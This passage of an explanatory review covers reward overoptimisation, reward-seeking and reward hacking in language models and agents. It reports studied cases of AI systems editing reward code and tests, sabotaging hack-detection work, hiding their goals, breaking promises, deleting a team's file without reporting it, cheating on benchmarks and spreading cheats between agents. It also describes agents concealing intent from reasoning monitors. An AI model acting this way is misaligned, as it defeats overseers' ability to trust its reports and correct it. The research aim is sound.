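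Gao and colleagues also tried a reference-policy penalty. At a given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so its effect on true reward was the same as stopping training earlier. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Many developers have since dropped the separate reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that quality, as judged by GPT-4, rises and then falls with these methods too. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fitted about as well, so the decline is better established than the exact formula. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and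 may have made it worse.

The experiment left out judges' own mistakes. The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so the curves show only the damage from learning those labels imperfectly.

### Why noise alone cannot explain the fall

Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then partly selects for noise that raises the score. If V is the variance of the true reward and N that of the noise, the expected true gain is V/(V + N) times the proxy gain. With equal variances, half of the proxy gain is real on average. The expected true reward still rises with the proxy at every level of optimisation.

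Because the gold score began to fall, Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length without limit, and the policy will eventually write answers far longer than anyone wants.

### Sacrificing what the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes, each of which people would like more of. Resources are limited, so past some point an agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. If the proxy includes only some of the attributes and optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the agent could lower it further to raise an attribute that the proxy rewards.

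One of their examples is a recommender system that affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Its true value is the sum of these four quantities, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. The designers reward only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts resources evenly towards those two, the total rises to 20, with all four at 5, and then falls to 14.1, with revenue and engagement at 7.07 and the other two at 0. The proxy, which is the sum of revenue and engagement, rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

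The damage here is limited because no attribute can drop below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss has no limit under two conditions. First, for any level of true value, the feasible states that reach it must form a compact set, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Second, an attribute the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough. Fully optimising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute then eventually pushes the true value below any chosen level. Diminishing returns on what the proxy rewards tend to make the compactness condition hold.

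*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) shows that a proxy can include everything people value and still lead to the worst available outcome if it gets the trade-offs wrong. For example, a delivery robot might have 10 units to divide between speed and safety. Its owner values safety twice as much as speed, but the proxy reverses those weights. Maximising the proxy puts all 10 units into speed, which is the worst possible division for the owner.

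In these models, the agent can trade one attribute for another very freely. A watering robot can ruin the carpet while watering the ferns, but it can't use its owner's savings to make them healthier. The argument applies better to systems with broad influence, such as a recommender that chooses what millions of people read.

### The direction of a reward

The space of visit counts also helps show how a decline happens. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) treats possible policies as points in a solid with flat faces, and each reward as a direction. Training on the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then along that face.

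The same thing can happen to a walker in a fenced field. The walker wants to get as far north as possible but follows a faulty compass that points east-north-east, 67.5 degrees off. Crossing the open field still takes the walker some way north, until they reach a fence that runs from north-west to south-east. The best way to keep moving in the compass's direction is then to follow the fence south-east, which takes the walker further south with every step.

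A decline is less likely when the angle between the two rewards is smaller. It becomes more likely as optimisation continues, because the direction has to change again at each new face.

This picture leads to a stopping rule. If designers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, they should stop as soon as

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy vector)

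In the field example, the compass vector has length 1, so the threshold for stopping is sin 67.5°, or about 0.92. Each metre across open ground gains 1 by the compass, so the walker continues. A metre along the fence gains only 0.38, so the walker stops on reaching it. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this rule prevents any decline in the true reward as long as the bound on the angle is correct.

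The rule is pessimistic, though. South-east is also 67.5 degrees from the compass direction. If the walker had wanted to go south-east, following the fence would have been right, and applying the rule would have lost that progress. In experiments, the rule prevented every decline but lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

The same experiments give a rough idea of how often the true reward declines. Karwowski and colleagues generated small grids, trees and random decision processes, drew pairs of random rewards, and blended each pair to make proxies at various distances from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 runs. Declines were neither rare nor inevitable in these small problems, but the figure isn't an estimate for real training, because designers don't draw their proxies at random.

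The size of an error in the reward is a poor guide to the damage it causes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies proxies that give a little reward for a step towards the goal. To put its main example in gardening terms, suppose a robot gets a reward of 100 for reviving a garden, and about 1,000 steps then pass before it can do so again. The best policy averages about 0.1 of true reward per step. If the proxy also gives 5 per step for standing by with a full watering can, a twentieth of the main reward, the robot maximises the proxy by standing there forever and gets no true reward.

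### Errors with heavy tails

Developers hope that a reference-policy penalty will prevent such a decline. Its success depends partly on how large the rarest errors in the proxy reward are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes *light-tailed* errors, whose extreme values become rare very quickly, from *heavy-tailed* ones. If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the optimal policy reach any level of true reward. If they are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward but no more true reward than the starting model.

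KL divergence from the reference policy grows slowly when a policy makes extremely rare answers more common but still rare. Suppose a policy gives the one in a trillion answers whose rewards are most overestimated once in a thousand times, and otherwise copies the reference policy. Its KL divergence is only about 0.02. If the reward errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, those answers have errors of about 7, which adds 0.007 to the average reward. If the chance of an error above x falls only as 1/x², their errors exceed a million and add at least 1,000. The KL penalty is equally small in both cases, and 99.9 percent of the answers are as good or bad as before.

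Kwa and colleagues searched existing reward models for extreme scores and found that the distribution of scores was consistent with light tails. Heavy tails are therefore probably not the main reason for the declines that developers have seen so far. They warn that future sources of reward may be different, since heavy-tailed quantities are common in the real world. Rewards based on money earned or clicks received could have heavy-tailed errors, but a verifier that scores every answer 0 or 1 can't, because its errors never exceed 1.

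Even when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, an algorithm that samples a few answers per prompt will almost never find a one-in-a-trillion answer with a very large error, unless training on answers with smaller errors gradually makes it more likely.

A reward with light-tailed errors can still be unsafe to optimise. In the television example, no error exceeded 12, yet a weak penalty still failed. The reassuring result doesn't apply there because no policy could earn a true reward above 1 per step.

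### From mediocrity to catastrophe

The boat in CoastRunners raced badly but harmed nobody. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) asks when optimising a fixed proxy leads to something much worse. It considers rewards that depend only on outcomes, however the agent brings them about. In its model, the designers fix the proxy, then the agent learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the best policy for that proxy.

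Their idea of catastrophe rests on a comparison. A humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a *random* reward function might rearrange the world into something nobody would recognise. Marklund and colleagues assume that the second result is far worse, and call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold V† somewhere between the two. They then prove that any proxy that avoids catastrophe must contain at least this much information about the true reward:

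(1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

V̄ is the expected true reward from optimising the best reward function chosen without knowing what people want, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of that reward. D is the KL divergence between two coin flips whose chances of heads are the two numbers in the brackets. D is large when good outcomes are rare. p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any single outcome, averaged over the environments it might face.

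The factor 1/p appears because the designers write the reward before they know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. A single good outcome may turn out to be unreachable, so they need to specify enough of them that the agent can reach at least one.

With V† = 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. People could not provide this through comparisons alone, because a comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit. But language models learn from far more text than that, and some of it also carries information about what people want. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome could take terabytes, and that a plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. Whether the total is impossibly large therefore depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

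It also depends on the unrealistic assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one tells us nothing about the others. People's preferences have far more structure. Anyone who dislikes one blackout dislikes nearly all of them, and a short sentence can rule out an enormous number of outcomes. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a reward, and argue that the bound can stay just as large if similar outcomes are about equally easy to reach. But they still treat the groups as independent, and leave more realistic generalisation to future work.

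The example of a failure is easier to assess than the bound. A utility company rewards a coding agent for reducing power cuts and for passing regular simulation tests. Most of the power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. Engineers could forbid both moves once they had thought of them, but the argument is that a capable agent would have too many other moves for engineers to forbid them all.

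The theory also has a more hopeful result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, however few bits the designers can supply, there is a proxy of that size that an agent can optimise to a limited degree and do better than an agent that knows nothing. The theorem doesn't show designers how to find that proxy or the right amount of optimisation.

By November 2026 the same researchers had replaced their measure of catastrophe. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes the older idea, based on an agent with an unrelated goal, as problematic because it depends on what such an agent could achieve in a given environment. The new definition uses two other reference values. *Baseline value* is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. *Orthogonal value* is the expected return of a sequence of states that has nothing to do with human preferences,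 drawn from the distribution with the shortest description as a computer program. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value)

In one of the paper's grid examples, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that reduces the return to 3.9 has undone half the benefit of earlier human effort, so η is 0.5. An agent that causes minor damage, comparable to knocking over a vase, and leaves a return of 7.7 is only about 0.01-catastrophic.

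Marklund and colleagues illustrate orthogonal value with an example set in Minecraft. An agent arrives after players have spent a long time building a city. If it filled the world with random blocks, it would destroy everything they had made. That would still be better than the worst case, which for a designer with a phobia of spiders might be a city of giant spiders. The example fits the usual worry that misaligned AI would wreck what people value as a side effect rather than out of malice.

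Because the definition averages over everything the designers are unsure about, it can hide rare disasters. A design that returns 10 in 99 cases out of 100 and 0 in the other has an average of 9.9. This is above the baseline of 7.8, so the design does not count as catastrophic for any η, even though it destroys everything one time in a hundred. The earlier information bound uses the old reference value, so it doesn't automatically apply to the new definition.

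### Which assumptions hold in real training

Most of these results assume a fixed proxy. Developers can instead collect new comparisons as the policy changes, as Christiano and colleagues did with their robots and games. Gao and colleagues use their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the true gain increases by βd ln k, so four stages would add about 1.4βd. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage, which Gao and colleagues did not test. New comparisons also can't correct a mistake that the judge keeps making.

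The hackability theorem assumes a policy can change slightly in every direction. A neural network usually has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of situation and action, so it can't make all those changes, and the theorem doesn't strictly apply. This offers little protection, because Skalse and colleagues give examples of restricted policy sets that allow a safe proxy and of others that don't, and nobody knows how to check which kind a large network has.

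Evidence is mixed on whether greater capability makes a flawed reward more dangerous. When Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the larger model did not exploit the proxy more. But they compared only two sizes, and their models could only write answers. A model that can edit the simulator can raise its score in ways those models could not. Skalse and colleagues also point to experiments in which the proxy and true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed, so it may not be possible to predict a collapse from a smooth curve early in training.

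Stopping early is a realistic precaution, but it requires some evidence about the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using occasional expert judgements to estimate the angle in their rule. If the estimate is too low, the policy's true reward can fall as far as it would have without the rule.

Real systems also differ from the agent in the catastrophe theorem after training ends. Marklund and colleagues note that developers often stop reinforcement learning early and deploy the model with fixed parameters. Such a model does not explicitly search for the policy with the highest proxy reward. It may still behave as if it were pursuing that reward, and their theorem does not establish whether training produces a model that does.

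## What trained models learn from a faulty reward

When training ends, the model stops receiving rewards and acts on whatever it has learned. Suppose the watering robot trained with the broken probe in the pot by the radiator, which rewards every watering. The robot may have learned a *specific exploit*, such as going to that pot and pouring. If the owner moves the probe to another pot, the robot keeps flooding the old one. Or it may have learned a *general habit of exploiting*. In a new house, it would try pot after pot until it found one that gave a reward regardless of the soil.

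It may also have learned *reward-seeking*, which means choosing actions according to what it believes its grader rewards. If this robot read a note saying that the owner now scores photographs of the plants, it would start arranging the photographs, even though photographs had never earned it a reward. All three robots behave the same way next to the radiator.

### Whether reward becomes a goal

Alex Turner argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that trained agents will not, by default, come to value reward as their main goal. A policy-gradient update strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action, whether or not the agent was thinking about reward. If an agent has never tampered with its reward, training has not reinforced tampering.

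*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that fits Turner's view. An agent was rewarded for collecting a coin, but although this reward was correct, collecting the coin did not become the agent's goal. It learned to run to the right instead, which earned the same reward because the coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level.

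Unlike that agent, language models have already been trained on text about graders, unit tests and reinforcement learning when their own reinforcement learning begins. A model can therefore try to predict what the grader will check, which helps on almost any task. Training can strengthen this tendency just as it strengthens running to the right. Turner's mechanism allows for this, but experiments are needed to show whether it happens.

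### From small exploits to sabotage

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model that learns minor exploits goes on to worse ones. They trained it on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious exploits, from flattering users' political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. Then they gave it a task it had never trained on, where it could edit the code that computed its reward. It edited the code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in seven of those it also altered tests that might have exposed the edit. A model without this training never edited its reward in 100,000 attempts.

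Tampering was rare, at about one attempt in 730, and the researchers had designed the tasks to lead towards it. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study closer to ordinary practice, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program early with a code that signals success. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because they could be exploited in these ways.

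The model learned to cheat, as expected. When it began cheating, its behaviour also worsened on evaluations unrelated to passing unit tests. It cooperated with malicious actors and reasoned about harmful goals. When asked about its goals, it often reasoned privately about hiding them behind a harmless answer. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. Ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved on agentic tasks.

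Nobody had rewarded the sabotage. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its pretraining text that people who knowingly cheat tend to be dishonest in other ways, so rewarding forbidden cheating also strengthens those other kinds of dishonesty.

To test this explanation, they left the reward unchanged but added a line to the training prompt stating that exploiting the tests was acceptable, a method called *inoculation prompting*. The model still cheated in over 99 percent of cases, but its broader misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. If cheating itself had caused the sabotage, permission should have made little difference.

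Anthropic also summarises a related experiment in which researchers trained a model on examples of test cheating, with prompts that asked it to cheat, and the model did not learn to cheat. A developer can therefore limit the damage from a faulty verifier without first finding every fault in it. But Højmark and colleagues warn that inoculation can still lead models to generalise in undesirable ways, citing *Conditional Misalignment* (2026), which found that common remedies can leave misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts.

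IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes exploits that behave like general skills, in that they carry over to new tasks, help a model find further exploits faster, and pass to other models that train on its output.

### Why reward-seeking is hard to see

Checking a model's work exposes habitual cheating, but a reward-seeker may not cheat at all. If the grader rewards honest work, a reward-seeker does honest work, as does a model that shares its developers' goals. The two behave differently only when the grader's criteria differ from the developers' goals, or when no grader is present.

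This makes reward-seeking hard to train away. The usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong rule is to add training cases where that rule fails, but a reward-seeker that correctly predicts the grader succeeds on those too. Punishing it for a lie may teach it only that this grader checks for lies.

A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals that it is trying to satisfy a grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes a case in which a user asked a model for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. But models can also act on beliefs about a grader without writing them down, and what they write often doesn't match what they do.

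Telling a model in the prompt what the grader wants is no more reliable. When Højmark and colleagues tried this, some models recognised that they were being tested. One reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that, so its reward-seeking looked like loyalty to the user.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, instead changed what models believed before testing them. They fine-tuned each model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks describing a world in which the grader rewards a certain style of code. The documents never described how AI models respond to the grader. This omission matters because Hu, Wright and colleagues found in preliminary work that training on documents that only discuss a model's tendency to reward hack can raise or lower its reward hacking.

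Teaching a model a single belief about what the grader prefers isn't enough to show why its behavior changes. For example, Python programmers can build a list with an explicit loop or with a compact form called a list comprehension. If a model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and starts to write them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues saw models draw such inferences in their early experiments.

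They therefore trained two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and the other learned the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions in the first copy) − (rate in the second copy)

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero. The researchers also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and against an invented European law, and repeated the test with two other style choices.

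To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap correctly identified the favoured party for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They blame weak training of that model, partly because the original model had already favoured the grader.

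### The o3 checkpoints

They then tested four checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) from the reinforcement learning run behind OpenAI's reasoning model o3. This run trained for capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users against leadership, so the late checkpoints had not just become better at absorbing documents about anyone's preferences. On two of the four main sets of tasks, though, the rise was small and the evidence was mixed.

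Preferences about loops are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues tested honesty next. In the new documents, either the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, or the other way round. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
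|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint could keep a promise, and did so nine times in ten when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Its 87 percent was close to its rate before it had seen any of the documents, so without them it behaved much as it did when it believed that the grader wanted the task finished. In a second test, where the model could falsify reports to a regulator, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

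In one transcript, the late checkpoint generated reasoning that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure and that an honest refusal would fail the unit tests. It then made the promise and broke it. Højmark and colleagues picked such transcripts by hand, so the transcripts illustrate the behaviour but don't show how common that reasoning is. Each percentage comes from about 300 runs.

### Reward hacking and sensitivity to the grader

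The same method can test whether learning an exploit changes a model's behaviour more broadly. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to pass by rewriting the unit tests. Højmark and colleagues gave the documents about comprehensions and loops to each model and its original version. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points before the reward-hacking training and 86 points after it. For Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

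None of the documents mentioned rewriting tests, and a model that had learned only to rewrite tests would have no reason to use the kind of loop the grader prefers. The increase suggests that training on one exploit also taught reward-seeking, at least in gpt-oss-120b. Redwood's staff separately had the impression that this model adopted reward hacking more strongly than Kimi did.

These results are evidence against the reassuring reading of Turner's argument, that a trained model has habits and no interest in its grader, but they don't refute his narrower claim. Højmark and colleagues measure whether behaviour depends on beliefs about the grader, which can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that wants it only to avoid being retrained. A model might also try to work out what the grader wants on coding tasks but never think about it in conversation.

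The evidence for a rise during training comes from one run of one family of models. Because the checkpoints had no safety training, the percentages don't describe the o3 that the public used. Most of the tasks were short. The fine-tuning might have changed more than the intended belief, and on the early checkpoint both sets of documents made broken promises less common. A result of zero would be hard to interpret, since the method needed a lot of adjustment before it worked. Future models might notice that someone has edited their beliefs.

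Evidence from inside Anthropic's models supports the same conclusion. According to Højmark and colleagues, the company found signs of unspoken awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. In Claude Fable 5, such unspoken reasoning increased during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation had helped the model earn reward.

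### How often current models cheat

Published rates of reward hacking range from almost none to more than half. In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker that includes a 25-scenario test of reward hacking. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives rates of 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7.

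*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute gave five leading models hacking tasks in July. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. That same month, in *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 security challenges and audited every run. The models passed 41.5 percent of the challenges on average, but only 26.1 percent without cheating. Some looked up published solutions, and others read the answer from the testing system's files. An earlier audit of the same benchmark had found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs.

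Kouremetis then told the models to solve the challenges legitimately. With the sternest version of the instruction, cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Part of the original cheating may therefore have occurred because the models hadn't been told not to cheat. But eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, and four cheated more with an anti-cheating instruction than without one. Cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the testing system.

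The rates depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1 percent on Gray Swan's scenarios. It cheated about 30 percent of the time on a benchmark of environments that make cheating tempting, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). In an experiment in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), it did not cheat in any of 84 runs, even when it could see that a colleague had cheated successfully.

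How many cheats an auditor catches depends on what it can see. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) reports figures from a benchmark where language models judge whether an agent cheated. With the false-alarm rate held at 5 percent, the judges caught 62 percent of cheats when they could read the agent's reasoning and 44 percent when they saw only its actions. Training can make that reasoning less informative. Vaid recounts an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read the agents' reasoning and its verdict counted towards their reward. Under strong optimisation, the agents kept cheating but stopped writing down that they intended to.

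### Better aims or better tracking of graders

The low rates for the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models could mean that these models have better aims, or that they have become better at recognising what a test rewards, which in a test of cheating is honesty.

Peralice tried to separate these explanations. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, hardly ever cheated in most of the tempting environments. In one where it did cheat, Peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent. The same line reduced the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent.

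A model with better aims should behave about as well whether or not someone announces a test. The line might have worked as a reminder to behave, much as Kouremetis's instructions did, but then Fable 5.1 should probably have responded to it too. Peralice also gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task whose grader had a known weakness, and the model exploited it. In some of the runs that first looked honest, the model had claimed to use different numbers from those in its code. Peralice did this work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and measured the effect of the added line in only one environment.

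Anthropic's own figures add some support. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with different safeguards. In 43 percent of audit transcripts, a reviewer with access to the model's internal activity judged that it treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. For three earlier models, the figures were between 32 and 36 percent. As cheema points out, the card doesn't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

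After security incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It also expects that reward hacking will become harder to reduce during training as models advance.

On this evidence, better tracking of graders probably explains part of the improvement in Fable 5.2. It could explain all of it only if the model recognised the environment as a test unprompted, because Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 even without the added line. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the benchmark score alone isn't enough to tell which of the two readings is right. Training two copies of a model with opposite beliefs about the grader could settle this, but Højmark and colleagues applied that method to o3 checkpoints and open models, not to the models that now score best.

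### Cheating that spreads between agents

Most of these rates describe agents working alone, but Vaid's experiments were mainly about teams. He tested 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on programming problems where one of the visible tests required a wrong answer, so a correct program always failed. He told the agents not to use tricks to pass the test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. Agents on a team could also read a shared record of one another's code, usually marked as accepted or rejected.

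| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after review by an AI that rejected nearly all cheats | 34% |

These agents had fixed parameters, so they learned nothing from reward during the experiment. They may have taken the record as permission to cheat, because it showed what the system accepts, or they may simply have found in it a method that worked. Vaid found signs of both. When he kept the cheat in the record but added a line saying that an audit had reversed its acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent, so permission mattered, but most agents copied the method without it.

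Agents also cheated without any example to copy. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given the sentence. Both groups had the same rule against cheating. This resembles the o3 result because information about the grader influenced the agents more than what they were told to do, though they may also have read the sentence as permission.

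Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on a second problem in the same conversation. The second problem had an empty record, and 70 percent of these agents cheated on it, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first problem also had an empty record. The difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, and the others 2 percent. Warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12 percent after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without them. But in smaller teams, 82 percent of agents still cheated after a warning if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes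 hidden tests.

It is uncertain how far this applies elsewhere. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. On a second problem in the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Behavior also varies by model. Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites another 2026 experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

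Something similar seems to have happened outside an experiment. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a group of OpenAI agents that used exploits that other agents had suggested on a message board. But an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the foundation considers it unclear how strong this spread was.

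## Treating the stated reward as evidence of the intended one

A reward-seeking model tries to predict what its grader will reward. Designers could instead build an agent that tries to work out what they meant when they chose the reward. Such an agent treats the stated reward function as evidence about the true reward, which it remains uncertain about.

### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where it can. She writes a reward function with dirt, grass and targets in mind. The robot then encounters lava, which she never considered, and may drive into it if it takes her reward function literally.

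Their method assumes that Alice chose a function that works well in the environment she had in mind. Each path ξ has a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of steps on each kind of terrain, and the reward for the path is a weighted sum of them, wᵀφ(ξ). Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote, w* the weights she meant, and M̃ the training environment. The probability that she writes w̃ is then

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[w*ᵀφ(ξ) | ξ ~ π(ξ | w̃, M̃)])

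Here π(ξ | w̃, M̃) is the probability that a robot optimising w̃ takes path ξ in the training environment, so the expectation is the true reward that Alice would get there by writing w̃. The constant β measures how good she is at choosing weights. At β = 0 she picks them at random, and at a high β she nearly always picks the best ones. The sign ∝ means that the probabilities of all the functions she might have written are scaled to add up to 1. To infer w* from w̃, the robot multiplies this likelihood by its prior probability for each candidate w*.

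Suppose Alice could have written only two functions, one that ignores grass and one that penalises it. If she minds grass, the first would earn her 2 on the training map and the second would earn her 4. If she doesn't, the first would earn her 5 and the second 4, because the penalty causes a detour. With β = 1, she writes the penalty with probability 0.88 if she minds grass and 0.27 if she doesn't. A robot that starts with even odds and sees that she wrote the penalty should be 77 percent sure that she minds grass.

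No path on the training map crosses lava, however, so its weight always multiplies zero. Lava's weight in w* could be −10 or +10 without changing the likelihood. Alice's function therefore gives no evidence about lava, and the robot's beliefs about it don't change.

A robot that maximised its *expected* reward would waste this insight. If −10 and +10 are equally likely, the average is 0, and the robot drives across. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it draw many candidate rewards from its beliefs and plan for the worst of them. (Liu and colleagues also plan for the worst, but over all rewards that correlate with the proxy.)

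"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland, where lava covered 5 percent of the test maps. The robot reliably avoided lava when it could recognise it as a separate terrain. In a second version, two sensors agreed about every cell in training, but in testing lava looked like grass to one and like the target to the other. A robot that took the reward literally could mistake lava for the target. The inverse-reward-design robot allowed that Alice might have meant either sensor's reading, so it went to a cell that both sensors identified as the target.

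In the hardest version, the robot received 50 numbers describing each cell, with no label for lava. When Alice's reward was a linear function fitted directly to those numbers, the results were similar. When a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, every method did much worse, because the classifier could label lava as a target before the reward function was applied.

The robot's caution would also lead it to avoid something unfamiliar but valuable, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask their designers follow-up questions. The method also has to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward function, and it can't recover the true reward if it isn't among the candidates. *Active Inverse Reward Design*, a follow-up from 2018, points out that the candidates can include functions the designer couldn't have written.

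The method can also repair only faults that don't appear in training, because it assumes that the stated reward produces good behaviour there. In CoastRunners, the score failed on the course where the agent trained, so an agent using this method would probably conclude that its designers wanted the boat to circle in a lagoon.

### Assistance games

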